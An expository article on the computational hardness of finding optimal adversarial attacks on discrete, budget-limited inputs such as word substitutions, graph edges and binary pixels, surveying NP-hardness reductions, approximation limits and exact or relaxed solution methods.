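# Why adversarial attacks on discrete, budget-limited inputs cannot be guaranteed optimal, and what relaxation and projection methods provide instead

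## The problem: finding the worst permitted change to a discrete input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually in a way a person would hardly notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which described tiny changes to photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. In one set of examples, the classifier labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". A harmful change is often easy to find, but for inputs made of separate parts, such as words or network links, no known efficient method can always find the most harmful change and confirm that no other is worse.

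An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such a change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies only the inputs to a deployed model, not its training data or the model itself. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, because a model that withstands them also withstands attackers who know less. For the same reason, a black-box attacker cannot guarantee anything that a white-box attacker cannot.

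### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. A loss function L(f(x′), y) measures how badly the model does on an altered input x′. It is small when the model gives the correct label with confidence, and it grows as the model moves away from that label. The feasible set F(x) holds every input that the attacker may produce. The attack problem is then:

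maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in F(x)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this maximisation as the inner part of a training problem. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to make the maximum small.

The feasible set comes from the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The "worst" change is only meaningful under such a model, because an unrestricted attacker could change a picture until it showed something else, and a model that then changed its answer would not be wrong. For colour photographs, the feasible set is usually continuous because each pixel may change by any amount up to a small limit. Discrete inputs can take only separate values, and their feasible sets depend on the kind of data.

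*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives each word in a text up to k − 1 possible replacements and lets the attacker change at most m words. In one example, a sentence about liking to eat lunch in a cafe, "like" may become "fancy", "love" or "adore", and "cafe" may become "restaurant", "cafeteria" or "eatery". A list of whole numbers, one per word, records the attacker's choice, with 0 for an unchanged word. *SAFER* (2020) defines the permitted changes in a similar way, with replacements taken from a fixed table of synonyms.

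A graph neural network labels the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, partly from the links (edges) between them. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, divide the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot change, and fragile ones, which the attacker may include or leave out. Their feasible set contains all graphs that differ from the original in at most B edges overall and in at most b_v edges starting at any node v.

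Software that reads cheques and number plates often converts the image to pure black and white first. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) therefore take x′ from {0,1}^d, so each of its d pixels is 0 or 1, and let the attacker flip at most k of them. On cheques, the software reads the amount in both digits and words and flags any disagreement, so the flips must turn both "100" and "one hundred" into the same wrong amount.

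An event camera records spikes, brief signals that each pixel emits when its brightness changes, rather than full frames. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can move existing spikes in time but cannot add, delete or resize them. Each pixel has one timeline for brightening and one for darkening. Both are divided into time bins (ten in the paper's experiments), and each bin can hold at most one spike.

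### Three kinds of budget

A budget limits how much the attacker changes. Suppose an attacker shifts three spikes by +3, 0 and −1 bins. A per-item budget limits the largest single shift (here 3), a total-change budget limits the sum of the shift sizes (here 4), and a tamper-count budget limits the number of items changed (here 2). Papers usually write these as ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 budgets, and Yu and colleagues define all three for spikes. A per-item budget of one bin lets the attacker shift every spike in the recording, but only by one bin. With a tamper-count budget of 4,000, or 2.45% of the spikes in their gesture-recognition data, the attacker can move only that many spikes but can place them anywhere on the timeline.

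When each item has only two states, the distinction between the number of items changed and the total size of the change partly disappears. Flipping a binary pixel or an edge changes it by exactly one, so the total change equals the number of flips. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this identity to replace a count of flipped features with an ordinary squared length.

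Several budgets often apply at once. Bojchevski and Günnemann limit changes both per node and across the whole graph, as does *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025). *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) combines a shared total with a cap on each coordinate. When a limit covers the whole input, every change the attacker makes in one place leaves less of the budget for changes elsewhere.

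### The number of candidates

If an attacker has a budget of ten flips and a graph with 1,000 edges that could be flipped, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten edges. A computer that tested a million of the resulting graphs every second would need about eight billion years to test them all. The number of versions of a text grows in a similar way, because it is the product of the numbers of options for each word. The short sentence about the cafe already has 1,296 versions.

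A large number of possible changes does not by itself make the worst one hard to find. A thousand names can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders, yet a computer can find the alphabetical one with roughly ten thousand comparisons, because each comparison can rule out a large share of the orders. Balkanski and colleagues give the number of ways to choose k pixels as the reason their problem is computationally hard, but that number alone does not show that it is.

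Some attack problems can also be solved exactly without checking every combination of changes. If each of the 1,000 possible edge flips added a fixed amount to the loss, regardless of the other flips, the attacker could find the best ten by running the model once per flip and sorting the results. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a similar method works for a model that adds up the outputs of many decision stumps, each of which compares a single feature with a threshold. The attacker calculates how far changing each feature alone could lower the score, and the optimal attack is to change the features with the largest drops, up to the budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann likewise find the exact worst case among exponentially many graphs in polynomial time for one family of graph models, as long as only per-node budgets apply.

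In neural networks in general, the effects of individual changes do not simply add up. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) shows cases in which flipping either of two edges lowers the loss but flipping both raises it. Scores for single flips then reveal little about the effects of pairs, let alone sets of ten. The problem is hard because it lacks any structure that would let a method discard many candidates at once, and proving that it is hard takes a different kind of argument from counting candidates.

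### Terms from optimisation and complexity theory

The gradient of the loss gives, for each coordinate of the input, the rate at which the loss rises if that coordinate increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A small step along the gradient raises the loss as fast as any step of that length can. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient with little more computation than running the model takes, and well-known attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool use it. But when each pixel must be black or white, a black pixel cannot become slightly lighter, so for discrete inputs the gradient describes changes that the attacker cannot make.

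A global optimum is a feasible input with the highest loss. A local optimum is a feasible input that no small permitted change, such as swapping one flipped edge for another, can improve. Suppose the budget allows two flips. Flips A and B raise the loss by 2 and 1.5 separately, and by 3.5 together. Flips C and D raise the loss by 5 if made together, but otherwise have no effect. Starting from A and B, replacing either flip with C or D lowers the loss, so a search that accepts only improving swaps stops there and misses C and D.

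NP-hardness is the usual formal meaning of "no efficient method". A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and the standard assumption is that no such method exists. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. Lei and colleagues do this for their text attack, starting from subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given target. The result concerns the whole family of instances, so the problem may still be easy for a short sentence or a specially structured model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in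 *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that trying every combination takes polynomial time if the number of changed words, r, is fixed. This helps when r = 2, but ten changes in a 100-word text with five replacements per word give about 1.7 × 10²⁰ candidates.

An approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that a method is guaranteed to reach. Lei and colleagues show that a greedy attack, which repeatedly adds the most damaging single replacement, has an approximation ratio of at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if replacements have diminishing returns. This guarantees a minimum score, but not that the attack succeeds. If the best feasible text would give the attacker's chosen label a probability of 0.75, the greedy attack is guaranteed to reach only 0.47, at which a model with two labels would still answer correctly.

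### Three tasks that share one name

Researchers use "attack" for at least three tasks:

- finding any feasible input that the model misclassifies;
- finding the feasible input with the highest loss;
- finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest adversarial change, but they describe computing it exactly as a hard problem and use an approximation. Mądry and colleagues look for the change that maximises the loss. Carlini and colleagues list both as common ways to define robustness, and add that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute.

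The feasible input with the highest loss may not be misclassified, even when another feasible input is. Consider a model with three labels and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. On one feasible input, the correct label gets 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. On a second, the correct label gets 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. The first input has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but the model misclassifies only the second. An attacker who wants a misclassification does better to maximise the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a related problem when attacking many nodes of a graph together. Maximising cross-entropy used up the budget on nodes that the model already misclassified, and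 minimising accuracy worked better.

Finding any misclassified input and finding the smallest change that causes misclassification are closely related problems. A method that could always determine whether a misclassified input exists within a given number of changes could also find the smallest number needed, by checking one change, then two, and so on.

### What an attack can claim

An attacker may claim that an altered input is feasible, that it succeeds, or that it is optimal. The first two claims are quick to check by comparing the number of flipped edges with the budget and running the model once. Optimality is harder to check because the input must do at least as much damage as every other input in the feasible set.

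A single permitted change that alters the prediction proves that the model is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed search proves the model robust only if it covered the whole feasible set or produced a certificate, which is a proof that no feasible input changes the prediction. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Yang and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem in BERT, a language model. Their attack succeeded on more than 89.7% of film reviews by changing 4.5 words on average, yet in over 90% of the regions they sampled, BERT withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9.

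Deliberate searches can also miss the worst case. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran an evolutionary search directly over edge flips, and it cut accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. The earlier attack had produced feasible graphs and caused many nodes to be misclassified, but it had not found the worst case. The new search kept improving with more computation, so we cannot assume it found the optimum either.

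Published robustness figures are therefore one-sided bounds. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), accuracy under a heuristic attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack does not try every substitution. Likewise, the smallest successful change an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest that exists. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high accuracy under a standard set of attacks may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and the evaluation does not show which. On gesture recordings, Yu and colleagues' attack succeeds more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes, but they state explicitly that they do not claim global optimality.

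## Why the worst case is hard to find even for ordinary networks with continuous inputs

Suppose an attacker may change every pixel of a photograph by any small amount. The pixel values can vary continuously, so the gradient describes changes the attacker can make. Finding the worst permitted change is still NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. The networks themselves cause this difficulty, even without discrete inputs or a shared budget.

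Most of the proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Such networks are very common, and a hardness result for them also applies to any larger class of models that includes them.

### On-off patterns

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied how to verify a ReLU network, which means determining whether any input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition. If the condition is that a wrong label scores higher than the correct one, such an input is a successful attack. They argued that the verification problem is NP-complete.

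For a problem to be in NP, its "yes" answers must have evidence that one can check quickly. The harmful input can serve as this evidence only if there is a bound on its length, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) noted in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that an input made of real numbers could take any number of digits to write down. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the bound.

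Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off also works as evidence. With this pattern fixed, every unit either copies its weighted sum or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes a linear function. The search for a harmful input is then a linear program, a problem with only linear conditions, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

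Solving one linear program for every pattern also finds the worst case exactly, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their solver skips most of these by solving the linear part first and splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Even so, checking one input to such a network can take a few hours (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, 2018).

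Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and very simple conditions on the input and output.

### Checking an attack and ruling one out

Verification covers many questions besides attacks, so its hardness does not immediately show that attacks are hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove hardness for attacks directly. They start from 3SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes every clause true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "A or B or not C", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

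Marro and Lombardi turn each 3SAT formula into a classifier with one input coordinate per variable. Every coordinate of the original input is 1/2, and the attacker may change each by up to 1/2, so the feasible set is the whole box [0,1]ⁿ. A coordinate above 1/2 stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The network labels the original input 0. It labels any other input 1 if the corresponding assignment satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. An attack therefore succeeds exactly when it finds a satisfying assignment, so an efficient attack that always found an adversarial example when one exists would solve 3SAT efficiently.

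Their theorem covers inputs stored with a fixed number of bits, as digital images are. The construction depends on this because the network converts each coordinate to true or false with a steep ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 over the smallest possible difference between two inputs. Later constructions do not use steep ramps, so the difficulty is not limited to networks that have them.

The same paper shows that checking an attack takes a single run of the model, but proving that no attack exists is coNP-complete. A successful attack is quickly checkable evidence that a network is not robust. Most researchers believe that, for coNP-complete problems, the opposite answer has no such evidence in general. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness, and more computing time would not help find one.

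A claim that an attack is optimal runs into the same obstacle, because it rules out every feasible input with a higher loss.

Defenders have an even harder problem. They look for parameters such that every permitted input keeps its label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, meaning it is among the hardest in that class, even for a single original input. Researchers generally believe that such problems are harder than any problem in NP. Marro and Lombardi offer this difficulty as one reason why new attacks so often break published defences.

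### A network that adds up satisfied clauses

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a much simpler network for the same purpose. The network has one hidden layer, and its weights all lie between −1 and 1, so it has no steep ramps. The input may be any point in the box [0,1]ⁿ.

Each variable again has one coordinate, xᵢ. The variable itself has the value xᵢ as a literal, and its negation has the value 1 − xᵢ. Every clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them, one per literal, compute max(0, value − 1/2), and the network multiplies each result by 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, average − 1/3), where the average is over the clause's three literals, and the network subtracts it. When every coordinate is 0 or 1, a clause contributes the following:

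| True literals in the clause | First three ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each satisfied clause thus adds 1/3 to the output, no matter how many of its literals are true, and each unsatisfied clause adds nothing. If an assignment leaves u of the formula's m clauses unsatisfied, the output is (m − u)/3.

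An attacker with continuous inputs could also try values between 0 and 1, but Soltanalian proves that they never help. Suppose that the attacker thresholds the input, replacing each coordinate of at least 1/2 with 1 and every other coordinate with 0. Let δᵢ be the distance that xᵢ moves. The output before thresholding turns out to equal a sum of rewards minus a sum of costs:

- each clause earns the average value of its literals, or 1/3 if the average is higher than that;
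- each appearance of variable i in a clause costs δᵢ/3.

If a clause is false after thresholding, each of its literals must have moved down to 0, so their values before thresholding were exactly the three distances δ. The clause added at most a third of the sum of these distances to the output, and its three appearances subtracted exactly a third of that sum, so its net contribution was at most 0. A clause that is true after thresholding contributed at most 1/3 before it. Since the thresholded input gives exactly 0 for every false clause and 1/3 for every true one, thresholding never lowers the output.

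The maximum over the box is therefore (m − u*)/3, where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. The output is −m/6 when every coordinate is 1/2.

A small example has three variables and the eight clauses that negate them in every possible combination. Any assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum is 7/3. Replacing the clause that fails when all three variables are false with a copy of another lets the all-false assignment satisfy every clause, which raises the maximum to 8/3. This example is small enough to solve by hand, but with hundreds of variables, deciding whether the maximum is m/3 or slightly lower means solving 3SAT. Soltanalian also built the networks for 18 random formulas and maximised each with an exact solver. The results matched the predicted values to within rounding error.

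Wurm gives a different network with two hidden layers, whose output on 0-or-1 inputs is the number of satisfied clauses. In this network too, no real-valued input does better than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to, even if the attacker may choose inputs outside the box.

These examples matter for any attack that replaces a discrete problem with a continuous one. If the inputs were black-and-white pixels, an attacker could allow shades of grey, find the best grey image and threshold it. On these networks, the grey problem has the same maximum as the black-and-white one, and thresholding loses nothing. The method is still inefficient because finding the best grey image is itself NP-hard.

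### A network that measures cuts

Soltanalian mentions an even simpler example, in which each node i of a graph has a coordinate xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the function adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. A ReLU network can compute this sum with two ReLUs per edge, because |xᵢ − xⱼ| = max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ).

If every coordinate is 0 or 1, the nodes form two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. The largest possible count is the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to find. Values between 0 and 1 again cannot raise the maximum. With all other coordinates fixed, the sum is a convex function of xᵢ, meaning that it never curves downwards, so it reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. The attacker can therefore move the coordinates to 0 or 1 one at a time without lowering the sum, so the maximum over the box is the maximum cut.

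Convexity often makes a function easy to minimise, but not to maximise. A convex function on a box has its maximum at a corner, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

A cube, with its eight corners as nodes and its twelve edges as links, shows how a gradient search can go wrong here. The best division puts every pair of neighbouring corners in opposite groups and cuts all twelve edges. Another division keeps each vertical pair of corners together and alternates the groups around the cube, so it cuts only the eight horizontal edges. Moving any one node from there towards the other group shortens two differences and lengthens one, so their sum falls. Every other small change, including one that moves several nodes together, also lowers the sum. An attack that takes small uphill steps would stop at eight, and nothing in the gradient there would show that twelve was possible.

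### Near-optimal answers

An attacker might settle for an input that is nearly the worst. Whether an efficient method can guarantee this depends on what "nearly" means.

For the clause network, a random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so a random corner of the box reaches at least 7/8 of the maximum on average. Improving on this guarantee is hard. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to tell formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 3m/10 for the second, so a method that always got within 9% of the maximum would tell them apart.

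An attack that reaches 7/8 of the maximum may still fail. Suppose the model makes a mistake only when the output exceeds 19m/60, halfway between m/3 and 3m/10. A random corner's average output, about 17.5m/60, is below this threshold. If we subtract the threshold from the output, so that a positive result means a successful attack, the maximum for a satisfiable formula is m/60 and the random corner's average is about −m/40.

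Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that in general no efficient method can guarantee reaching any fixed fraction of the maximum. They build networks for which it is hard to tell whether the maximum over a box is positive. An efficient method that always reached some fixed fraction of a positive maximum, even 0.001%, would find a positive output whenever one existed, and so would answer that question.

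This result depends on where the output's zero is set, because adding a large constant to the output would make every input look nearly optimal as a fraction of the maximum. An attack's margin has a natural zero, since it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Guaranteeing a fraction of the best margin would therefore guarantee finding a successful attack whenever one exists. The 63% guarantee for the greedy text attack requires replacements to have diminishing returns, a property that networks in general lack, so it does not conflict with this result.

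Attackers who want the smallest harmful change face a similar limit. Weng and colleagues measure a change by the sum of its sizes over all coordinates. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the smallest harmful change to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For a sense of scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons, though the theorem concerns how the factor grows with n.

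Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. The version for 0-or-1 inputs is easy to follow:

1. Each set has an input coordinate, which is 1 if the attacker chooses the set and 0 if not. The original input is all zeros.
2. Each element has a hidden unit that outputs 1 if the attacker has chosen at least one set containing it, and 0 otherwise.
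3. The output is positive only if all these hidden units are at 1.

The smallest successful change then switches on as many coordinates as there are sets in the smallest cover. Weng and colleagues adapt the network to real-valued inputs, where an attacker might try to switch on many sets partway. They prevent this by counting a set only when its coordinate is close to 1, so a partial change makes the perturbation larger without covering anything. The limit also applies to certified lower bounds on the smallest change. If a method always gave a lower bound within a factor α of the true value, multiplying that bound by α would give an upper bound within the same factor.

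### Networks with few inputs

In all these constructions, a larger formula or graph needs more input coordinates. The problem may be easier with only a few coordinates, and images may effectively have far fewer dimensions than pixels. Froese and colleagues examine how the difficulty depends on the number of input coordinates, d.

An exact method is efficient when d and the number of layers are small constants. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region, it is fixed which first-layer ReLUs are on, so the next layer's boundaries are straight too. The method subdivides the regions layer by layer, then solves a linear program in each. Many of the 2ⁿ patterns never occur, which keeps the number of regions manageable for small d. One hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs creates at most about 500,000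 regions with two inputs, but the limit rises to about 2.7 × 10²³ with ten.

In general the method takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description, where n is the largest number of units in a hidden layer and ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because the exponent must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

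The proof needs a network that encodes a hard problem in very few inputs. The problem is to decide, for a graph whose nodes have k colours, whether one can pick a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Each node has its own whole number, and setting an input to that number chooses the node. For each colour, the network outputs a narrow spike of height 1 when the input is near the number of any node of that colour. For each pair of colours, it adds another spike of height 1 when the two inputs sum to the same total as the numbers of two nodes joined by an edge. No two pairs of nodes have the same sum, so a sum can identify an edge.

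With five colours, there are five spikes for nodes and ten for pairs, so the maximum is 15 if a suitable choice exists and at most 14 otherwise. The number of inputs stays at five however many nodes the graph has, but the hidden layer grows with the graph because it needs three ReLUs per node and three per edge.

Depth can make the problem hard even when the input dimension is small. If the number of layers has no limit, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a one-dimensional input ever gives a positive output.

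### Trained networks

All these proofs use networks built to suit the problem, but nobody trains a network to encode a random 3SAT formula. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that the proofs don't account for how likely such networks are in practice. A critic could fairly say that training produces smoother, more regular functions, on which ordinary attacks may come very close to the worst case.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiments give this objection some support. They ran seven simple or well-known attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, on about 2,250 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found and compared its distance with the true minimum computed by an exact solver. These distances exceeded the minimum by only about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR10.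 For 98% of the CIFAR10 images, the difference was smaller than one step in the brightness of an 8-bit pixel.

But the networks were small, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver could not handle larger ones. With standard training, the CIFAR10 networks classified only around half of the unaltered images correctly. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to establish the minimum for about 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR10 ones. The comparison excludes these examples, which may well be the ones where the attacks did worst. The results also cover only changes to continuous pixel values with a separate limit on each pixel. They are good evidence that attacks can be nearly optimal on small trained networks, but we cannot infer from them how far this extends to larger models or other kinds of budget.

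One hard family of networks is enough to show that no efficient attack is optimal on every network, so that claim stands despite the objection. But the objection does affect what we should expect on a particular trained model. Guaranteeing that an attack is optimal on that model requires identifying a property of the model that makes the problem easier and proving that the attack exploits it.

### Adding noise to the weights

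One possible property is that trained weights are not exact. The clause network relies on exact weights such as 1/3 and 2/3, so small random errors might destroy the hard cases. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on carefully designed problems but is fast in practice. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses a problem, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. The simplex method is efficient by this measure.

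Soltanalian asks whether the same is true of exact ReLU verification. An adversary chooses a network, and every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.05% of the largest weight allowed. The theorem shows that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every such network, unless randomised polynomial-time methods can solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe.

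The proof works because the distance between the maximum output and the threshold grows with the size of the formula. The threshold is 19m/60, and the maximum output is at least m/60 above or below it. The noise also has more effect in a larger network, since there are more weights to disturb. Soltanalian bounds the total shift in the output by adding up how much each disturbed weight could change it. At this noise level, the bound averages less than about 0.009m, while the distance from the threshold is at least about 0.017m. Both grow in proportion to m, so the average bound stays below that distance as the formula grows. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the 64 or more clauses that the proof uses.

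Someone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore use it to solve the original logical problem. They would build the clause network, add the noise and run the verifier, whose answer would almost always be correct for the formula.

A hard problem does not automatically survive noise in this way. In a simulation, Soltanalian joined up to 128 small clause networks and measured the noise level at which the bound stopped guaranteeing the answer in half of the trials. When every small network contained an unsatisfiable formula, that level stayed at about 0.0011 regardless of size. When only one of them did, the gap no longer grew with the network, and the level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085. This is why the proof has to start from Håstad's theorem, in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail, rather than from ordinary 3SAT, where the difference may be a single clause.

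The theorem shows that hard networks do not depend on perfectly tuned weights. It does not resolve the broader objection about trained networks, because an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. A clause network with slightly noisy weights is still very different from a network trained on photographs, even if that network's weights are slightly noisy too. Soltanalian states that the result does not predict how long verification takes on trained networks. The result also does not rule out efficient methods for networks that have a special architecture, large margins produced by training, or only a few ReLUs that can switch on or off within the feasible set. With 20 such ReLUs, there are about a million patterns to check, however many other units the network has. Complete verifiers, which always reach a correct answer given enough time, benefit from having few such ReLUs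 when the permitted change is small.

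## What discreteness and a shared budget add to the difficulty

The difficulty that a budget adds is easier to see in an ensemble of decision stumps, or one-question trees, than in a neural network, which can be hard to attack under any budget. In a stump ensemble, a given change to one feature has the same effect on the total score whatever happens to the other features, so any difficulty must come from how the budget limits the changes.

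Wang and colleagues show that the difficulty of this problem depends on the budget. If each feature has its own limit, the attacker moves each one to its worst permitted value. If the budget limits how many features can change, it is enough to sort them by the damage they can do, which takes about T + d log d steps for T stumps and d features. But if the budget limits the total size of the changes, finding the worst case is NP-complete. The same is true of every ℓp budget with a finite, positive p, which limits the sum of the changes' sizes after each is raised to the power p.

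### From knapsack to an attack

The proof starts from the knapsack problem. Given items with weights and values, can one choose some of them with a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D? For p = 1, the translation into an attack works as follows:

1. Each item gets its own feature and its own stump. The stump's threshold lies above the feature's current value by the item's weight.
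2. When the feature reaches the threshold, the score falls by the item's value.
3. The score starts at D − ½, and the model changes its answer if the score falls below zero.
4. The attacker may change the features by at most C in total.

Moving a feature part of the way to its threshold achieves nothing, and moving it past the threshold wastes budget, so choosing an attack amounts to choosing items. If the values are whole numbers, the attack succeeds exactly when the chosen items have a total value of at least D. An efficient attack that always succeeded when success was possible would therefore solve knapsack. (Wang and colleagues start the score at D, but starting it half a point lower avoids a tie at zero.) For other values of p, the distance to the threshold is the p-th root of the weight.

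The features in this construction are real numbers, but the score jumps at each threshold, so the useful changes are all-or-nothing, like flipping a pixel or an edge.

### A worked example

Suppose three changes are available, the cost budget is 10, and the attacker must lower the score by 12.

| Change | Cost | Score reduction | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
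| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

Choosing the changes that lower the score most per unit of budget can miss a successful attack. This strategy selects A, which leaves 4 units, too few for B or C. The attack stops at a reduction of 9 and reports failure. But B and C together use exactly 10 units and lower the score by 14, so the model is vulnerable.

If a tamper count of two replaces the cost budget, sorting selects A and either of the others, for a reduction of 16. This is the exact optimum because each change counts once toward the limit. If each feature had a separate limit of 6 instead, the attacker could make all three changes, for a reduction of 23.

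The ratio rule fails only because the attacker cannot make part of a change. If the attacker could make four fifths of B, using 4 units of the budget to lower the score by 5.6, then adding this to A would lower the score by 14.6 in total, the most any mixture could achieve. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) uses this kind of fractional optimum to bound what an attacker can do to a graph. In the example, the bound rules out a reduction of 15 but not one of 14.3, although the real maximum is 14.

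The ratio rule can also do much worse than it does here. Suppose the budget is 10, one change uses 1 unit and lowers the score by 2, and another uses all 10 and lowers it by 10. The rule picks the first change, which leaves too little budget for the second, so it achieves only a fifth of the best possible reduction. Replacing each 10 with a larger number can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

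### Solving the problem with a table

Dynamic programming solves the example exactly. It considers the changes one at a time and records the best reduction for every budget from 0 to 10:

| Changes considered | Budget 0–4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6–9 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A and B | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Each entry comes from comparing two options. For the last entry, the attacker can leave C out and keep the reduction of 9 from the row above, or use 5 units of the budget on C and add its reduction of 7 to the best reduction available for the remaining 5 units, which is also 7.

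This is consistent with the hardness result because the table needs a column for every unit of budget. A budget of a billion needs a billion columns, even though the number has only ten digits. Running time that grows with the size of the numbers, rather than with their number of digits, is called pseudo-polynomial. If the costs are small whole numbers, such as shifts of a few time bins, the knapsack problem alone is not a serious obstacle.

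Feature changes can be any real number, so Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and always round in the attacker's favour. Their table gives a score at least as low as any real attack can reach. If that score leaves the prediction unchanged, the model is robust. In the example, steps of 0.1 give the correct maximum reduction of 14, but steps of 5 give 23 because the rounding lets the attacker make all three changes.

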